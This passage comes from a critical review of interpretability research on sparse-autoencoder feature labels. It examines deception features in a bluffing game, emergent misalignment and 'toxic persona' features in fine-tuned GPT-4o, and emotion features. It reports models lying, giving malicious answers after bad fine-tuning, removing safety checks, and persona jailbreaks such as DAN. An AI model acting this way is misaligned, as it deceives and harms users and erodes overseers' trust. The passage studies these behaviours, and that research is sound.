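However, suppressing a topic is much easier than suppressing a lie. To mention bananas, a model must use one of a few words, and steering can make those words less likely. But a false claim to be a Snail can use the same words as a true one. A fairer comparison would test whether turning down the deception feature stops the model from discussing deception. If it did, the label would accurately describe the topic but not the behaviour.

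Weak effects would also have been easy to miss. Llama 3.3 70B belongs to a group of models that lied in 90% to 100% of ordinary games. If suppressing a feature cut the rate to 75%, the model would still have about a 24% chance of lying in all of five games. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many games they ran at each setting, and they did not steer random features for comparison. They reasonably call the observations preliminary, since the tests were informal and run on a dashboard.

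An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but also badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a feature called "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts where it otherwise did not.

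The last exception is the study's best evidence that a feature with a deception label can affect lying at all. The exception about linking words shows that searching by label can miss relevant features. A search for "deception" would not have found that feature, yet it produced the kind of admission that DeLeeuw and colleagues had been trying to get from the deception features.

### Letting the data choose

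In another experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and looked for features that separate two kinds of response. They collected answers to 149 prompts about insider trading from a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They used simple rules to sort the answers into "engagement", where the model makes the trade, "helpful", where it finds the trade without making it, and "refusal", which covers everything else. They then ranked features by the absolute difference in mean activation between engagement and refusal.

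They did this with an SAE for the 70-billion-parameter model and another for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Only the smaller model's SAE had labels, and the paper lists four of its features as the most discriminating. According to their labels, feature 10180 is about the regulation of securities markets, 17289 about financial transactions, 23723 about code for executing trades, and 48374 about fields that hold quantities in structured data.

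DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the SAE captures "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns", but the labels suggest that the features reflect a more mundane difference. A response that places an order probably contains a quantity and a trading command, which a refusal probably lacks. It is not entirely clear whether the activations come from the responses or only from the prompts. If they come only from the prompts, the features could reflect which wordings tend to lead to a trade.

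Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it, so even perfect separation would not amount to detecting deception. The evidence for separation consists of heatmaps and two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which place similar items close together, and includes no test on new prompts.

The two SAEs gave similar results, which DeLeeuw and colleagues read as a sign that ethical representations may be robust across model sizes. But the larger model appears to have generated the responses for both analyses. If so, the smaller model's features were separating texts by what the larger model had done. That would suggest the features reflect a difference in the texts, not an ethical decision by the smaller model.

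### The same label and claims of consciousness

A month later, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that features with deception labels had a large effect on a different behaviour. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, they first prompted seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on focus itself and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Depending on the model, between 66% and 100% of the answers described an experience. Control prompts, such as a request for a history of the Roman empire, produced almost no such answers except in Claude 4 Opus.

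Berg and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and the same Goodfire features to examine whether these answers were role-play. They present results for six features, including "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona" and "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". The last has the same label as the feature that did not change the lie in the Snails game, and is very likely the same feature.

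After the prompt about focus, the researchers asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly. They varied each feature between −0.6 and +0.6, with ten runs per setting. They also steered random groups of two to four features together, suppressing them in 50 trials and amplifying them in another 50. The table shows the results of the combined steering and the later checks. The last two rows are ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over 20 trials.

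| Measure | Suppressed | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is conscious, after the prompt about focus | 96% | 16% |
| Reports experience, after any control prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Toxicity of answers to toxic prompts | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Bias of answers to political prompts | 1.35 | 1.90 |

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Suppression gave the better score in 28 of the 29 subject categories that allowed a comparison.

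Turning up the features labelled as role-play and deception made the model claim to be conscious less often. Berg and colleagues reason that if these claims were only role-play, the steering should have produced more of them. Taken at face value, they argue, the result implies that the model's denials may be the role-play. They suggest that the features could belong to a general axis of honesty, because the same steering changed the answers to factual questions. They do not claim that the models are conscious, and they allow that a model could imitate human self-description without representing the imitation as pretence.

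One objection is that developers train models to deny being conscious, and suppressing the features might simply weaken the effect of that training. Berg and colleagues reply that the same steering produced no claims of experience after the control prompts, including one that asked for ideas about consciousness, so the topic alone was not enough to produce such claims. A general loss of restraint should also have made the model more willing to write violent, toxic or sexual text, but suppression did not have this effect.

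These replies make a general loss of restraint unlikely, but a narrow habit of denying consciousness could still weaken without one. Berg and colleagues concede that settling this will require studying base models, which have not had the training that could produce such a habit. They also describe the ratings for forbidden topics as at or near the minimum under both kinds of steering. That is hard to reconcile with a toxicity rating of 2.05, and amplification seems to change more than honesty.

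### What the steering result needs from the labels

The argument about role-play holds only if the labels describe what the features make the model do. If the label "acts of deception" describes only a topic, turning the feature up should make the model write about deception, and there is no reason to expect it to deceive more.

With the features amplified, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" in one run and described its words as "a fabrication of awareness" in another. Steering seems to have put the idea of pretence into the text. A model already writing about its own awareness can easily bring in pretence by saying that the awareness is fake. Amplification could therefore produce denials without making the model any more or less honest.

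The TruthfulQA result is also ambiguous without the unsteered model's score, which the text does not give. If that score were 30%, suppression would have made the model more truthful. If it were 60%, both settings would have made the model less truthful, amplification more so. A wrong answer on this benchmark is often a misconception the model picked up from its training data, so a model can get more questions wrong without telling more lies.

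Berg and colleagues varied the prompt and the topic in their controls, but they always steered the same kind of feature. Steering random features hard enough to disturb the model equally might also have changed the answers, but they did not test this. The test matters because the model may have given the possible answers nearly equal probability after such a strange prompt, which would make its answer easy to change.

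Suppression is also a problem when the feature is already inactive, as the deception features in Gemma mostly were, because there is nothing to remove. Adding a negative multiple of the feature's direction then pushes the activations the opposite way, possibly to values that rarely occur in normal use. The effect could be large and still reveal little about what the feature does when it is active.

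### Can both studies be right?

One study found that steering these features does not stop a model from falsely claiming to be a Snail, and the other found that it changes whether a model claims to be conscious. These findings are compatible, but the first is hard to reconcile with the interpretation that the features control the model's honesty in general. If they did, suppressing them should have made the model admit that it was the leader of the Slugs.

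Berg and colleagues could reasonably answer that bluffing in a game is not dishonest in the relevant sense, because the prompt tells the model to win and the rules practically encourage lying. But such a bluff is clearly role-play, so the role-play features in their set should affect it. Perhaps they would, particularly if several were suppressed together. The occasional success with three features in the Snails game leaves that possibility open.

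The labels are unlikely to be entirely wrong, because features unrelated to deception would probably not make a model write about illusion and fabrication. Both studies are best explained if many of these features represent deception or pretence as a topic. Such features could be inactive during a plainly worded lie, and steering them could have little effect on the lie but still change how a model describes itself.

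This reading does not fully explain why suppression raised the rate of "yes" answers to 96%. Perhaps the prompt about focus already makes the model more likely to answer yes, as it did with the other seven models, and suppression removes the usual disclaimer about simulation.

Two experiments would help settle this. Researchers could steer the same groups of features at the same strengths in both tasks, with random features as a control. They could also follow the prompt about focus with a question whose answer is known, such as "Are you a human being?" If suppressing the features made the model say yes to that too, it would be hard to argue that suppression makes the model more honest.

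### How a label can fit and still miss

If every passage shown to the labelling model is a novelist's or journalist's account of one person deceiving another, "deception" is a fair summary. "Third-person accounts of deception" would be better, but nothing in the passages forces the model to add that qualification.

Scoring the label on fresh passages is unlikely to reveal that the feature is inactive on lies. If one ordinary passage in a thousand contains a lie, a test that uses 50 ordinary passages for comparison has a 95% chance of including no lies. The label "deception" can therefore get an excellent score even if the feature has never been active on a lie. Labels can also get high scores on untrained networks, which is a separate weakness.

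Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, designed a test for the texts that a feature misses. Sensitivity here is the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. The test has four steps:

1. Collect 15 activating passages from two million tokens of text. Ten are the strongest examples, and the other five come from a sample weighted by activation strength. Each passage includes ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
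2. Show the passages to GPT-4.1 mini, without any label, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the model and its SAE.
4. Calculate the share of new texts that activate the feature.

If a feature for watermelons is active on seven of the ten new texts about watermelons, its sensitivity is 0.7.

The main results come from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those with fewer than 15 activating passages and those that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. Most of the remaining features scored well. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

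Poor sensitivity affected 82 of the 1,347 features that Tian and colleagues could test, or about 6%, though they describe it as affecting many interpretable features. It could be more common among the features they could not test. The filter favours simple features that need little context, and recognising deception often requires a lot.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, human annotators compared individual texts with a feature's activating passages, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature "unrelated" or "weakly related". The samples are too small to draw conclusions from the gap between 79% and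 83%, but the check is good evidence that the features failed to activate on texts that should have activated them.

Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity. In Gemma Scope, it ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The decline also appeared in seven types of SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one is active in its place. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on a passage about algebra if the SAE also has an algebra feature.

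Absorption might explain why the "deception and betrayal" feature did not activate in the game. A narrower feature, perhaps for denying a secret role, might have activated instead, with a label that the keyword search did not match. To find such a feature, researchers would have to compare feature activations on lies with those on truthful versions of the same statements.

An overly broad label is the more likely explanation. The SAE in the Gemma test had only about 16,000 features, and smaller SAEs tend to have more sensitive features. A feature for third-person accounts of deception could activate on every such account, and so have a sensitivity of 1.0, but never activate when the model itself lies. The sensitivity test would not reveal this, because it deliberately leaves out the label and generates more text like the text that already activates the feature.

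Tian and colleagues came across the problem while designing the test. When they added machine-written descriptions to the prompt, the generated texts became less likely to activate the features. After inspecting samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were sometimes too general and imprecise.

### When people check the labels

Human checks of machine-assigned categories give fairly reassuring results on a narrower question. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, compared SAE features with brain scans of people listening to stories. GPT-4 classified each feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction or other, based on the 20 tokens that activated it most, with a few words of context. Two graduate students in computational linguistics reviewed 500 features per layer, 100 from each category.

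The overall disagreement was 14%, and the annotators moved 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic into another category. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With five equally common categories, chance agreement is 0.2. Observed agreement of 0.86 would then give a chance-corrected agreement of (0.86 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.83, which is close to the reported value and strong by the usual standards. But at an error rate of 11%, roughly 740 of the 6,700 or so semantic features used in the brain comparison may belong in another category. Guo and colleagues reran their analysis with some labels deliberately altered and found the same overall pattern. This suggests that averages over thousands of features are robust to labelling errors, but it does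 not show that any particular feature is labelled correctly.

The categories are also very broad, so an annotator can agree that a feature responds to meaning rather than grammar without agreeing that the meaning is deception.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, used narrower categories in a study of whether models infer connections between unrelated events. They used GPT-4o to generate candidate categories for each feature from its most activating tokens and some context. Two experts then assigned the categories independently, agreeing on 84.2% of the features (kappa = 0.79), and a third settled any disagreements.

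This figure measures only how often the experts agreed with each other, not how accurate GPT-4o was. Both experts had seen GPT-4o's suggestions before deciding. If a suggestion was plausible but wrong, both might have accepted it, and their error would have counted as agreement. A better design would hide the suggestions from at least one expert and report how often that expert chose the same category as GPT-4o.

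Even with that change, the experts would still judge features by the texts that activate them. They could notice that GPT-4o's label did not fit those texts, but not that a feature labelled "deception" fails to activate when a model lies. To find that out, someone has to collect examples of models lying first and then check whether the feature activates on them.

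## The persona features found in GPT-4o

Researchers can also start from a misbehaviour, search for the features behind it, and label those features last. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with the company's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

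Betley and others discovered the effect in models fine-tuned on insecure code. Wang and colleagues reproduced it and added eight areas of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each area and three sets of answers to them, one correct, one with obvious mistakes and one with subtle mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. They then asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the replies. The misalignment score is the share of replies that show an intent to harm or that promote illegal or unethical acts.

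The original GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 0%, and training it on correct answers did not produce misalignment. Training on insecure code raised the score to 17.7% in one experiment, and training on subtly wrong health advice raised it to 61.5%.

### Ranking features by what fine-tuning changed

The SAE has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any token. Wang and colleagues trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which has had no chat training, using about 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They applied it unchanged to the chat model, before and after fine-tuning. They expected the relevant representations to form during pre-training. If fine-tuning created a new representation, this SAE could miss it.

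For each feature i, they computed

Δᵢ = (mean activation in the fine-tuned model) − (mean activation in the original model)

on the 44 test questions, and averaged the result over nine misaligned models: the one trained on insecure code and the eight trained on obviously wrong advice. A feature's number is its place in this ranking, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest increase. The top 1,000 went on to the next stage.

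Both models read the same questions, so differences in wording can't explain a change in activation, as they could if the method compared two sets of text. Other effects of fine-tuning could still explain it. For example, a feature for a breezy, overconfident tone might become more active as the model becomes more malicious. The ranking does not subtract the changes that follow training on correct answers, and it has no significance test or minimum effect size.

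The ranking is fairly stable. Wang and colleagues report that a single misaligned model is enough to bring the most relevant features to the top. When they repeated the ranking on samples of the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, four of the ten features they eventually kept were still in the top 100, but two fell out of the top 1,000. These results are evidence that the features distinguish a model before bad training from the same model afterward.

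### From a thousand features to ten

Next, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features by adding the feature's decoder direction at every token. The added vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation vector at that layer. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the addition rotates the activation by about 22 degrees, which is a large change.

The researchers kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For every feature, they chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the replies were incoherent. The final list contains the ten most effective features. Feature 10, later named "toxic persona", ranked first and raised the misalignment score from 0% to 57%, while the tenth-ranked feature raised it to 6%.

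Wang and colleagues do not report steering with features drawn at random from the rest of the dictionary, a control that mattered in several earlier cases. The steep drop within their own list partly compensates for the missing control. If strong steering along any feature made GPT-4o malicious, many of the 1,000 candidates should have done so, but the tenth-ranked feature reached only 6%, which suggests that few did.

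In the opposite test, the researchers subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models, and misalignment fell. This is stronger evidence because they had not used this test to choose the ten features. The ten therefore have good evidence for a causal role, better than any feature in the reasoning or deception studies.

But steering does not show that the increase measured after fine-tuning causes those models to misbehave. The researchers scaled the steering vector to the length of the whole activation vector, so it could be much larger than the change that training produced. A closer test would be to return feature 10 in a misaligned model to its level in the original GPT-4o, change nothing else, and measure how much misalignment remained.

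Steering with the features also reproduces only part of what bad training does. Wang and colleagues tested steered and fine-tuned models on a wider set of 179 prompts. The table gives some of the results as percentages. Unsteered GPT-4o scored 0 or 1 on every row.

| Behaviour | Feature 10, toxic persona | Feature 31, sarcasm and satire | Feature 55, sarcasm in fiction | Trained on obviously wrong health advice | Trained on insecure code |
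|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 57 | 38 | 23 | 60 | 20 |
| Illegal recommendations | 54 | 43 | 78 | 96 | 14 |
| Wrong facts | 0 | 22 | 18 | 84 | 12 |
| Invented facts | 16 | 81 | 71 | 100 | 68 |
| Satirical or absurd replies | 1 | 39 | 59 | 4 | 2 |

Raising feature 10 produces a similar level of overall misalignment to training on bad health advice. But the trained model gets facts wrong 84% of the time, while the steered model never does. Feature 10 seems to make the model malicious without making it give the bad advice that the other model was trained to give. Wang and colleagues say that no single feature matches the profile of any fine-tuned model, and that how features relate to behaviour needs deeper study, perhaps at the level of circuits.

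More than one direction can produce misalignment in GPT-4o. Features 10 and 55 both do, and their decoder directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.02.

In a smaller experiment relevant to the deception features in Gemma and Llama, Wang and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4o on code that cheats its tests and ranked features in the same way. One feature was most active on conversations in which one character lies to another. Increasing its activation in the original GPT-4o made the model more likely to answer confidently when the question required a tool it didn't have. So a feature whose top examples are about other people's lies can still affect a model's own honesty. Unlike Wang and colleagues, who chose features by their effect, DeLeeuw and colleagues chose them by label and found little sign of this in the Snails game.

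### Where the word "persona" comes from

The researchers labelled the ten features only after this selection. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most, taken from a public collection of web pages and another of real chats, and combined their own interpretations with descriptions by OpenAI's o3 model. Six of the other nine labels relate directly or loosely to sarcasm, such as "sarcastic advice" and "scathing review". The remaining three are "conflict in fiction", "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative".

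There is more evidence about feature 10. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. Its decoder direction points towards tokens such as "killing" and "executions", and steering with it produces replies in the style of a comically evil character. Its inputs and outputs agree, unlike those of the "reputation" feature in Gemma, so "toxic" looks like a fair description.

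The label "persona" is harder to establish, partly because the paper uses the word in two ways. Its review of earlier work uses "persona" for any consistent quality of a model's responses, including a stylistic one. The steering results largely support the label in this sense. But Wang and colleagues interpret feature 10 as representing a simulated character with consistent traits, rather than a particular trait. OpenAI's public summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), likewise describes personas as types of people that a model can act like.

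The steering results don't show whether the feature represents a character or a trait. A direction for "wish to cause harm" would also produce illegal suggestions and murderous replies, and a reader would probably think they sounded like a comic villain. The grades don't distinguish the two either, because the grader must count a harmful reply as misaligned even if it seems to be a joke. The evidence for a character is mainly the texts that activate the feature.

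One experiment tests feature 10's label on new text. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a model pick out the jailbreaks that tell the assistant to adopt a detailed, transgressive persona. The feature's peak activation separated these jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93.

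The second figure is more useful because both groups are attempts to get harmful output, but only one uses a character. This is semantic validation, which few of the catalogues discussed so far include. However, persona jailbreaks tend to be long and to share stock phrases about ignoring the rules, which could account for some of the difference between the groups. The paper does not report the two comparisons that would settle whether feature 10 represents a toxic character. If it does, the feature should be inactive when a prompt asks the model to play a kindly grandmother, and also when a text is vicious but has no character, such as an anonymous list of insults.

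Evidence from another model gives the persona account some support. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. The trained model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona or "DAN", a character from a well-known jailbreak, in its chains of thought. It did so more often than the original o3-mini, but in fewer than one chain of thought in ten. This shows that personas can play a part in emergent misalignment, but it doesn't establish what feature 10 represents, because no one applied the SAE to o3-mini.

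### Telling misaligned models from aligned ones

The increase in feature 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all nine areas. The ranking had used some of these models, but not those trained on subtly wrong advice, so selection alone does not explain the result.

In this comparison, however, every misaligned model had been trained on wrong answers and every aligned model on correct ones, so a feature that responded only to the kind of training data would also have separated them. Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and wrong answers, so that wrong answers and misalignment no longer always occurred together. With only 5% wrong answers, feature 10 was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared once wrong answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

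"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that feature 10 could give early warning of misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss. The model trained on cheating code supports this. It scored 0% on the main test although feature 10 was more active, and on other tests it removed safety checks in 45.7% of cases, compared with 22.9% for a model trained on honest solutions. However, the feature would also have flagged models trained on between 5% and 75% bad code, in which the main test found nothing wrong. These could be early warnings or false alarms, because nobody has measured whether those models misbehave in ways the main test misses.

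Bad training data alone doesn't explain the activation either. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, including naturally wrong mathematics solutions, feature 10 was not very active. Some of these models gave replies that the grader marked as misaligned, but mostly when they were also becoming incoherent. The synthetic answers may have activated the feature more because GPT-4o had written them to be wrong on purpose, and deliberately bad advice reads differently from an honest mistake.

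Another measurement helps explain why training would make feature 10 more active. Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature made every set of wrong advice more probable and almost every set of correct advice less probable. Training on wrong advice therefore directly favours higher activation of feature 10. This is consistent with the 0% for wrong facts in the table, because steering can make a wrong answer slightly more likely without making it the answer the model gives.

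### Retraining, and a feature that falls

To test how lasting the change is, Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment score had dropped from 17.7% to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with health advice. The paper reports this as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four make 140. Some misbehaviour remained on the wider set of tests after 180 steps.

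Feature 10's activation fell as the models recovered. This is consistent with a causal role but does not test it, because retraining changes many features at once. With the health advice, the activation stayed above its original level even after the misalignment score had fallen almost to zero, so a moderate increase in feature 10 is not enough to cause visible misalignment.

The first ranking covered only features that rise. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, applies the same method to the 1,000 features that fall the most. Feature −1, which had the largest drop, repaired misaligned models better than any other feature. Raising it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all of them. It is most active on instructional web pages and on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and OpenAI calls it the "assistant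 persona" feature.

Lowering features of this kind in the original GPT-4o caused only limited misalignment. Lowering feature −1 made the replies "creative, abstract, and whimsical". OpenAI concludes that features like the toxic persona actively cause misalignment, while features like feature −1 protect against it.

The second feature on the repair list is most active on obituaries and other sad news. Raising it also makes misaligned models behave better, perhaps because a grieving tone is hard to combine with malicious content. If the researchers had named features by their steering effects alone, they might well have called this one "alignment", a label nobody would choose after reading its top examples.

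### What researchers have reproduced in other models

The ten features work across many misaligned models, but all of those models are GPT-4o with different fine-tuning. Outsiders can't repeat the steering because OpenAI has not released the model's weights. Evidence that such features exist in other models has to come from open models, and the studies of those models reproduce different findings.

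Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and others (2025), who produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned replies 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time. In the GPT-4o family, the smallest models had high misalignment scores even after training on correct answers, probably because they were too weak to answer properly. A high score in a small model is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of a copy trained on correct data.

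Wang and colleagues also describe work by Soligo and others (2025), who subtracted a model's average activation on aligned replies from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models reduced their misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), separately trained models in the Soligo study converged on nearly the same direction.

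A single direction found from an average difference can be consistent with GPT-4o's almost perpendicular features, each of which causes misalignment, because the average difference can be the sum of several features that usually rise together. But such a direction has no label and provides no evidence about toxic characters or sarcasm, so it only weakly supports the GPT-4o catalogue in particular.

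The closest replication is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), which compared SAE features in four open-weight models before and after bad fine-tuning. Features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation rose, while features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant fell. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

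These results match the GPT-4o work on which features rise, which fall and what steering does. They are good evidence that the general pattern is not limited to OpenAI's models, but they do not show that different models contain the same feature. Two models have different activation spaces, so their feature directions cannot be compared by angle. The match is based on labels and similar steering effects, so a "jailbreak persona" feature in one model might respond to very different texts than feature 10 does. Running the same texts through both models and comparing activations would be a more direct test.

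Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the source of the features that control misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This agrees with the top examples for feature 10, but both findings are the same type of evidence. Showing that such stories create the features would require training a model without those stories.

Two further papers from 2026 question the persona account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already present in the model, but points out that work on activations has found persona and style entangled. They could be entangled in the GPT-4o list too, since it has so many sarcasm features. The paper includes a test meant to separate the two, and random controls of matched size, which the GPT-4o study lacks.

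*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning on harmful data damages a model's ability to keep different personas distinct and stable. Wang and colleagues favour an account in which the personas stay intact and the assistant shifts towards a harmful one. To test between these accounts, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in various personas as the original model does. If the assistant still turned malicious while the model's other personas remained undamaged, a shift between personas would be enough to explain emergent misalignment.

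## A catalogue of emotion and style features in Llama and Gemma

The studies of persona features in open models matched features across models by their labels and steering effects. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) were more systematic, running similar searches in two model families and testing the catalogue entries in both. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which are further trained to follow requests. The catalogue lists features that make a model write about a particular emotion, speak in a particular first-person voice or follow a rule of creative writing such as "show, don't tell". Both SAEs have 131,072 features and read the residual stream about halfway through the model, at layer 15 in Llama and layer 20 in Gemma.

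### Scenes written by hand

Presa and Oliveira wrote their own contrast texts. If the model under study had generated them, what counted as an envy scene would have depended on how that model represents envy. Texts found by searching a huge collection of web text would have favoured whatever is common there.

For "show, don't tell", they wrote 60 scene prompts and had each model write every scene under three instructions: narrate freely, avoid clichés, and convey emotion through the body and the senses without naming it. The second instruction is a useful control because a feature for careful writing in general should become more active under both the second and the third.

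For emotions, the researchers used 27 categories that the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner published in 2017, with five scenes for each. They also wrote 24 pairs of passages with the same content in two styles. Half the pairs test defamiliarisation, which describes ordinary things as if they were strange, and half test narration from deep inside a character's point of view. Neither version contains emotion words, so these cannot separate the two. In Llama, this search found a feature for defamiliarisation that passed 7 of 10 tests, but no clean feature for the deep point of view.

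Five scenes per emotion is very few, so a feature can easily match a setting the scenes share instead of the emotion. The Llama feature that best picked out the confusion scenes, number 57497, promotes the words "street", "city" and "sidewalk". When Presa and Oliveira steered with it, Llama wrote about people lost in cities, and the judges classified none of the seven texts as confusion. For a while the researchers believed that Llama's training had blocked the emotion.

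### One feature through three stages

They then searched for confusion from the output side. The first stage of their method, vocabulary projection (also called the logit lens), gives every token v in the model's vocabulary a score for each feature:

score(v) = w · u_v

Here w is the feature's decoder direction and u_v is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of token v. A high score means that the feature would directly make the token more likely. The calculation needs no text, so it can cover all 131,072 features in seconds. However, like direct logit attribution, it misses effects through later layers. For Llama's feature 88159, the top tokens include "clarify", "misconception", "misunderstanding" and "confusion".

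In the second stage, a language model rates from 1 to 10 how well each feature's top 25 tokens fit a definition of the emotion. Feature 88159 received a 10.

In the third stage, steering, Presa and Oliveira added a vector of length 14 along the feature's decoder direction while Llama wrote a scene. Five language models then read the scene and chose its main emotion from a list of 12. A scene counted as a success if at least three models chose the target emotion. Steering with feature 88159 succeeded in all three scenes.

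The third stage is necessary because the word ratings can mislead. A Llama feature for "comedy" also got a 10, but steering with it mostly produced scenes that the judges called embarrassing. A feature that promotes "atmospheric", "feeling" and "impact" got only a 7, but steering with it produced awe in all three scenes.

Presa and Oliveira also steered with two features that they had picked without regard to meaning. The judges labelled the output of one of them, number 120000, as "confusion" in six of seven scenes, because the text was incoherent and they had to give it a label.

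This control casts doubt on the result for feature 88159. If a feature that only garbles the text passes six times out of seven, it has about a 63% chance of passing three times in a row. The steering strength of 14 was also the highest used for any of the first 12 Llama emotions, and stronger steering is more likely to garble the text. At the same strength, the feature for aesthetic appreciation produced "confusion" three times out of three. The promoted words make feature 88159 a better candidate than a random one, but they would also fit a feature for clearing up misunderstandings, which can happen without anyone feeling bewildered. A separate rating of coherence would help to show whether steering expressed confusion or only garbled the text.

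### Twenty-seven emotions and very few texts

Presa and Oliveira report success for all 27 emotions in Llama and 23 of them in Gemma. In Gemma, admiration, entrancement and surprise each passed in one of two texts, and adoration failed in both.

Each entry rests on few texts. Each text uses a different random seed, which fixes the model's random choices. The stated rule requires a feature to succeed in at least four of seven texts, with no other emotion reaching two. Only two of the first 12 Llama features had seven texts, while seven had three. The first 12 Gemma features had two each. A feature that works half the time would succeed in all three texts one time in eight, and in both of two texts one time in four.

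Presa and Oliveira argue that chance cannot explain the coverage, because if five judges each picked at random from 15 emotions, at least three would agree on the target only 0.27% of the time. But the judges do not pick at random, as the incoherent "confusion" texts show. The relevant comparison is how often steering with an unrelated feature produces each emotion, and two random features are too few to measure that. Presa and Oliveira acknowledge this and suggest using 50.

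The researchers also made many attempts at each emotion. When the obvious features failed, they tried other strengths, combinations of features, and 11 features for first-person voices. As an invented example, suppose an unrelated feature produces a text judged as envy 10% of the time. It would pass both of two tests 1% of the time, but if the researchers tried 30 such features, at least one would pass about 26% of the time.

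Presa and Oliveira list seven mistakes they made, which makes their catalogue easier to assess than most. In their search for confusion, they treated a feature for a setting as a feature for an emotion, trusted the word ratings, and counted incoherence as confusion. They also relied on one judge, who might call horror "dread" and so miss it. They searched texts for fragments such as "bor" in a way that missed "bored" and "boredom", and undercounted the words for seven of the 12 emotions. Another mistake concerns steering strength.

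The seventh is about language. They steered with each of the first 12 features after prompts in English, French, Spanish and German, with two texts per language. In Gemma, 11 of the 12 features passed all eight tests, but the text often switched to English. The anger feature produced loops of the English word "angry" after French, Spanish and German prompts, and the judges accepted them. Llama mostly stayed in the language of the prompt. The paper says that nine Llama features passed all eight tests, but its results show only five.

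### What a judge of the text can confirm

Gemma's envy feature, number 124613, passed at a strength of 1,600. It made the model produce incoherent prose containing words for envy, and the judges chose envy because of those words. This shows that the feature can make Gemma write "envy", but not that it is active when the input describes a man who cannot stop looking at his neighbour's new car, or that Gemma uses it to infer what he feels.

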